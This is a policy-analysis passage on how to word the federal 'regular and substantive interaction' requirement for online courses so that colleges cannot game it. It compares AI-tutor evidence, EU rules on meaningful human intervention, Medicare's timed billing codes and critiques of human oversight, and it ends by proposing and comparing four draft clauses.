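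*StudentBench* (2026) is the most direct evidence for this argument. Researchers randomly assigned students preparing for questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. With little guidance from the researchers, the AI tutors planned and taught the lessons and wrote the practice problems. Their students gained as much as the human tutors' students, to within a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. That margin is about as large as the entire gain Li and colleagues found over a term, so the two groups could still differ by an amount that matters to a college.

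The objection is also stronger against the duty to schedule contact than against the duty to reach out to students in trouble. The evidence for scheduled contact is thin. Academic contact had no visible effect in the largest recent study, and a live session can't teach anyone if nobody attends. Outreach to students in trouble had effects that lasted for years in one experiment, and a correlation in online courses points the same way. If the Department wanted to defend the interaction requirement on grounds of learning alone, it would do best to start with outreach.

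Nobody has shown that messages to struggling students must come from a person to be effective. A trial could settle much of this question. A college would give two groups of students the same AI tutor for a full term. Instructors would write to struggling students in one group, and an AI agent would write to them in the other. The college would then compare completion rates and scores on a supervised exam. The federal rule discourages such a trial because students in the agent's group could lose part of their grants. A college could run it with students who don't receive federal aid, but they are less likely to be the students the requirement is meant to protect.

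## Writing an interaction requirement that is hard to game

Anyone who rewrites the interaction requirement has to consider both honest colleges, which want to know what they must do, and colleges that want to spend as little as possible on instructors, which want to know what they can leave out. An auditor may also have to apply the same words years later with only a few records.

While the Department was negotiating the 2020 rule, WCET wrote that colleges need standards they can comply with, but that those standards must not infringe on academic freedom. It added that "regular" is hard to define for competency-based programs because students move through them at their own speed.

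The drafter also has to stay within the law. The statute requires interaction with "the instructor", so a rule that accepted software alone would probably fail in court. The U.S. Department of Education cannot regulate academic quality, and it wrote in the 2020 preamble that fixing a timeframe, sequence or frequency for the listed activities would go beyond its powers. That limit may be less strict than the preamble suggests, since the Department had proposed a weekly minimum during the negotiations.

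### Five ways to comply on paper

A college can use any of the following without meaning to cheat. For example, an overworked instructor might reuse last year's announcements, just as most teachers reuse their slides.

The easiest way to game the requirement is to hold office hours that no one attends, which the word "opportunity" in the current text permits. A reviewer who asked for attendance records would see that no students came, and might notice that the office hours were held at ten on a Tuesday morning in a course for people with day jobs. Neither fact matters under the current text, as long as the instructor performs two of the listed activities somewhere in the course.

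Template announcements rely on the phrase "providing information", which is half of one of those activities. Suppose an instructor wrote a good explanation of confidence intervals in 2023 and set the platform to post it every autumn on the Monday of week six. The post is about the content and arrives on schedule. Some reviewers would probably accept it, since ACCJC accepts narrated slides as providing information, though one can object that a broadcast isn't an interaction. But reviewers would find the same text in last year's course and in other instructors' sections, and it wouldn't mention anything this year's students had said or done.

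A college can also relabel its staff. An instructor must meet the accreditor's qualifications and be responsible for delivering the content, and a college can write both into a job title. It might rename its advisers "faculty mentors", or give one qualified person a very long class list. Hall (2026), in *AIMing for Innovation and Student Protections in College Accreditation*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls the second tactic the "instructor of record loophole", in which one faculty member appears as the instructor for thousands of students while automated platforms or other students do the daily teaching. Hall feared that the Department would open this loophole by loosening its definitions. The Department didn't change them, but they never limited how many students an instructor may have. A reviewer would notice job descriptions that don't mention teaching, or messages that never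 discuss the course's subject.

An instructor who approves AI-written comments without reading the essays exploits the words "providing feedback". It would show if she posted a batch of long comments within minutes or couldn't say in conversation what any of the essays argued.

Nothing in the definition permits an AI agent to post under the instructor's name. A college can do this without being caught because the rule doesn't require evidence of who wrote a message, and the platform's log shows only the account that posted it. A reviewer would need other signs, such as an agent with permission to post, messages sent while the instructor was teaching elsewhere, or an instructor who doesn't recognize an exchange with her student.

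Colleges can now legally rely on office hours that no student attends, and a drafter can stop that by changing a word in the definition. Approving AI output without reading it and using AI agents both already fall short on the better reading of the current rule. A stricter definition would therefore do little to prevent them unless it also gave reviewers a way to find out what happened.

### What a drafter can require

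A numeric requirement is the easiest kind to write and check. If the rule requires weekly contact, a college can plan for it and an auditor can count it. Minutes are a better unit than messages because software can now produce messages for almost nothing, while an instructor's hour costs as much as it did before. But instructors would have to log their own minutes, since they are the ones who know them. Colleges also tend to supply only the required amount. If the rule required twenty minutes per student, a teacher who would have spent forty minutes with a struggling student and none with a strong one would have to give each of them twenty.

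Another approach is to name a responsible person. *Proposed Definitions for Regular and Substantive Interaction* (Klein and Matthews, 2019), a memo to the subcommittee that prepared the 2020 rule, proposed letting a team act as the instructor if at least one member met the accreditor's criteria for faculty and provided the interaction. All members had to be employees of the college, which would have excluded a contractor's staff. According to Higher Ed Dive, a revised Department proposal went further, requiring a subject expert to lead the team and making such experts responsible for assessing students' learning. The final definition contains none of these conditions.

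Two commenters also wanted colleges to tell students which of several teachers was the instructor of record. The Department didn't adopt that either, although it would have put little burden on colleges. Naming the instructor gives students someone to complain to and reviewers someone to question, but as Hall's example shows, it doesn't by itself prove that the person teaches.

The choice between requiring an opportunity for interaction and requiring an actual exchange caused more argument. The U.S. Department of Education said it required only an opportunity partly so that a college could demonstrate compliance through the design of its program, without documenting each interaction. However, a program's design doesn't show whether anyone takes part.

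Requiring instructors to respond to students' work would partly solve the attendance problem. Students must hand in work to pass, so an instructor who responds to it reaches everyone still taking part, whatever their schedules. Klein and Matthews came close to this by requiring "systematic and continual assessment of student learning outcomes", but a weekly automatically graded quiz would have met that requirement.

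A duty to respond to evidence about a student, such as a failed test or two missed assignments, has the best research support, since outreach did more than general contact in the available studies. A college can't meet this duty just by scheduling events. But the college decides what evidence requires a response, and it can choose a threshold that few students cross. An AI agent can also write this kind of message very well. The duty would therefore help students more than it would help an auditor check compliance.

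A rule that tested outcomes would avoid the question of who teaches. If students pass the licensing exam, it arguably matters little whether a person or a program taught them. Jason Delisle and Nat Malkus made a related argument about Western Governors in an article that Education Next quotes. They wrote that the Inspector General "prioritizes financial propriety above all else" and had applied old rules about seat time to a university with strong outcomes.

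Accreditation is moving in this direction. The American Council on Education's *The U.S. Department of Education's Proposal on Accreditation* (2026) summarizes the text that negotiators agreed on in May. Under that text, accreditors would judge student success by measures that include licensing results, completion rates, standardized test scores and earnings relative to the cost of attendance. Spitalniak reports that the Department largely kept the negotiated language. WCET expects that online colleges may have to show that such measures suit the working adults they enroll.

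Student outcomes are a poor substitute for an interaction requirement. They are known only after the government has spent the money, and a college can improve them by setting easier exams or admitting stronger students. The statute would also still require interaction, whatever the results. Reviewers could better use outcomes to decide where to look first, for instance at a program where nearly everyone passes the courses but few pass the licensing exam.

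Finally, a drafter can leave the detail to accreditors, who are allowed to judge academic quality and can revise a standard faster than the Department can revise a rule. Their record on this requirement is mixed. According to *Regular and Substantive Interaction in Distance Education Programs*, the Inspector General found in 2015 that the Higher Learning Commission had not adequately overseen competency-based programs, especially on interaction. A 2016 audit found that the Western Association of Schools and Colleges couldn't reliably identify correspondence programs. ACCJC, which samples finished courses, has done much better.

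The new accreditation rule gives accreditors competing duties. According to ACE, they must check that a college has enough appropriately qualified instructors and evaluates them regularly, but that it keeps enough flexibility in staffing. They must also try to reduce barriers to new delivery models. The negotiators for students and for veterans abstained from the vote on that text.

The interaction requirement's vague wording made it hard to enforce and discouraged colleges that were trying to comply. Because its key terms were undefined, the Inspector General could recommend that Western Governors repay $713 million, and Federal Student Aid could then drop almost all of it. Colleges also told the Department that the ambiguity was holding back new programs because they feared an audit.

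The more precise 2020 wording has the opposite drawback, because a college can now work out the least it has to do. It is not known how many colleges aim for that minimum. Meeting it can take as little as an hour and forty minutes a week, as in the lean plan for the statistics course.

### "Meaningful" intervention in European data protection law

European lawmakers have faced a similar problem with automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The article applies when a bank lets software refuse loans, but not when an employee makes the decision.

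The word "solely" leaves the same kind of loophole as "opportunity" in the American rule. A bank could have an employee click "confirm" on each automated refusal and claim that a person had decided. European regulators anticipated this. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes their guidelines, under which a company can't escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

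The word "meaningful" therefore comes from guidance, and regulators have had to explain what it requires. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority AEPD, repeats that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. It also says companies should record how far people are involved and at what stage. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, adds that a person must actually intervene, not just be able to. The American rule, by contrast, accepts the possibility of interaction when contact is scheduled.

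Courts seem able to enforce a word like "meaningful", but slowly and not very predictably. Several Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal sued the company in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber replied that members of its risk team had made the decisions. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in most of the drivers' cases because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. The wording of the law hadn't changed between the rulings, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees knew and did.

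Later that year the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court treated the agency's automated credit score as itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* calls this a broad interpretation of Article 22. A similar approach to AI-drafted feedback would be stricter than the reading set out earlier for online courses, because an instructor who read each essay might still draw strongly on the software's assessment.

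In March 2025, nearly seven years after the GDPR took effect, the Dutch data protection authority still thought that nobody had fully defined meaningful intervention. It published final guidance that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes a four-part framework that requires the people assessing a case to consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used. For someone drafting a federal rule, the most useful idea in the European material is probably this test of what the person knew and could have changed, because a reviewer can ask an instructor about both.

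### Medicare's timed contact

In remote monitoring, patients use a connected device at home, such as a blood pressure cuff, and clinic staff watch the readings. Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays separately for the time staff spend managing the patient's treatment, in 20-minute blocks. The main billing code covers the first 20 minutes in a calendar month, "requiring interactive communication with the patient/caregiver during the month". AASM's *2025 2026 Telemedicine Payment and RVU Comparison* (2025), a price list from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, gives the 2026 payment as $51.77, with $41.42 for each further 20 minutes.

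Until 2026, a clinic that spent 19 minutes on a patient could not bill for that time. Medicare then added a code for the first ten minutes, with the support of the telehealth industry's lobby group, ATA Action (2025). The code pays $26.05, according to Health Recovery Solutions' *2026 RPM and CCM Reimbursement Codes and Payment Updates*, and a clinic can't bill it in the same month as the 20-minute code. Staff must speak with the patient or caregiver in real time at least once, as ChronicCareIQ's *Care Management Updates from Medicare in the 2026 CMS Physician Fee Schedule* explains.

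Even the 20-minute requirement was open to interpretation. In December 2020 the agency that runs Medicare announced that all 20 minutes had to be live communication with the patient. A month later it corrected itself, and other staff time spent on the patient's care now counts too, as long as there is some live contact. The Maryland Health Care Commission still describes the new codes as covering less than 20 minutes of "interactive communication", although the code is worded to count staff time that includes such communication.

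The payment steps also give a clinic a reason to stop at each threshold, since it earns nothing more between the tenth and twentieth minutes or between the twentieth and fortieth. The timed code did not ensure that patients got the whole service, either. In *Additional Oversight of Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare Is Needed* (2024), the health department's inspector general found that about 43 percent of patients in the program had not received all three of its parts, which are setup with education, the device, and management of the treatment. Some patients' devices sent readings, but no one billed Medicare for acting on them.

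Medicare is nonetheless stricter than the Department on the most important point, whether a conversation takes place. If the patient never answers the phone, the clinic can't bill for managing the treatment that month, however often it offered to talk. Medicare can be this strict because a missed conversation costs the clinic about $52. Under the aid rules, a course that fails the requirement reduces its students' grants, and enough such courses end aid for the whole college. A rule with such a heavy penalty has to be lenient, or officials will hesitate to apply it. The limits on correspondence study are in the statute, so the Department can't make the penalty proportionate by itself, but Congress could.

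### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

A more basic objection is that rules of this kind don't work, however carefully one drafts them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in government. He reports that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, since they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He also reports that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing the algorithm.

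Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case before it went ahead.

For online courses, this is an argument against any rule that only requires an instructor to "review" AI feedback. An instructor with 350 students and a queue of fluent, mostly correct drafts will soon approve them without checking them. The college can then advertise instructor-reviewed feedback, and the instructor takes the blame when students learn something wrong from the software.

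One reply is that the instructor does more than check a machine. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) distinguishes oversight that corrects an AI system's decision from human involvement that is part of making the decision. Most of the required interaction resembles the latter. An instructor who teaches a live session or calls a student who has failed two quizzes isn't supervising software, so Green's evidence about people who monitor algorithms has little bearing on how well she does either, though it applies directly to AI-drafted feedback.

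People may also oversee better when they know the subject and have time. The British trial of supervised AI tutoring is mildly encouraging, but its tutors were taking part in an experiment, and a college under pressure to cut costs may not give its instructors as much time.

Green's proposal still suggests a requirement that the current rule lacks. A college could have to show, before a course begins, that its instructor has enough hours for the work it assigns her. In the statistics course, commenting on three reports from each of 350 students would take 210 hours. If the college pays the instructor for 60, a reviewer can tell without examining any comments that she can't be reading all the reports.

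### Four draft clauses

The four clauses below are invented, and each takes a different approach. They would be additions to the current definition.

1. **Count.** An instructor shall contact each student individually about the course content at least once every two weeks.
2. **Named instructor.** The college shall tell each student which instructor is responsible for them, and shall record that instructor's qualifications, total number of students and paid hours.
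3. **Response to work.** In each third of the course, an instructor shall read work by each student and respond to it, or try to reach any student who has submitted nothing.
4. **Explanation.** A written response counts only if the instructor can tell a reviewer, without notice, what in the student's work or question prompted it.

The table shows whether a college relying on each strategy could still satisfy each clause. The last two rows give the extra time an honest instructor would need in the 35-student statistics course under the shared and lean plans from the earlier example.

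| | Count | Named instructor | Response to work | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours no one attends | Stopped | Still works | Stopped | Still works |
| Template announcements | Still works, if sent to each student | Still works | Stopped | Stopped |
| Relabeled staff | Still works | Harder | Still works | Harder |
| Approval without reading | Still works | Harder in large courses | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Caught if a reviewer asks |
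| Agent under the instructor's name | Still works | Harder in large courses | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Caught if a reviewer asks |
| Extra time, shared plan | About 18 hours a term | A few minutes | None | 15 minutes, if sampled |
| Extra time, lean plan | About 32 hours a term | A few minutes | About 21 hours a term | 15 minutes, if sampled |

The count does worst because it stops only the empty office hours and takes an honest instructor the most time under either plan. An AI agent could meet it for every student in the college overnight. In the shared plan, the instructor's feedback on reports covers three of the seven fortnights, and she would owe 140 messages in the other four. Her outreach to struggling students might cover 32 of these. The other 108 would take ten minutes each, and many would go to students who are doing well and have nothing to ask. A monthly minimum would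 take less time, but instructors could game it in the same ways.

The named instructor clause adds almost no burden. It makes Hall's loophole visible without banning it, since a student could learn that her instructor has 2,000 other students. A reviewer can use the record of hours to calculate whether the instructor had time to read the work they approved, but this exposes unread approval only in large classes. With 35 students, the hours will look plausible whether or not the instructor reads anything. The clause does little about advisers whom an accreditor has accepted as instructors, because the federal definition lets the accreditor decide who qualifies.

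The response clause helps students most. It ties the interaction to work they already have to hand in, so they don't have to attend anything, and its last few words cover students who have stopped doing the work. The statistics course has a report due in each third, so an instructor on the shared plan already complies. An instructor on the lean plan would have to start reading the reports, which would turn the lean plan into the shared one and nearly double her hours.

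Colleges with large, cheap courses would object to this, with some justification. At 350 students, the reading alone takes 210 hours, and no study has shown that three personal responses a term raise completion or test scores. A drafter would have to defend the clause partly as a protection for public money, since it obliges the college to commit a qualified person to each student. The drafter could also ask for one response in each half of the course, which would reduce the lean plan's extra work to about 14 hours.

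The explanation clause applies the European test of what the person knew. It is the only one of the four clauses that catches an agent in a small course, and it leaves instructors free to use AI drafts. An honest instructor may not remember an essay from two months ago, so the reviewer should let her open it first. But then an instructor who never read the essay can skim it and improvise. Asking about several students makes this harder, especially if the reviewer also asks what each student did next.

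The clause also depends on sampling. If reviewers look at 56 of a college's 250 online courses, they have roughly a one in five chance of picking the course of a single instructor who lets an agent write to her students. They are almost certain to catch a college that uses agents in all 250. This weakness is tolerable because one instructor's shortcut affects a few dozen students, while the whole college could lose its aid if it used an agent in every course.

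Together, the last three clauses make all five strategies harder and add almost no burden for a college on the shared plan. Colleges could challenge the response clause in court, because it sets a frequency and the Department has doubted its power to set one. The explanation clause should be safer, since it concerns how a college proves it has met a condition for federal money. The Department could try it first in its own program reviews, by asking instructors about a few comments in each course it examines.
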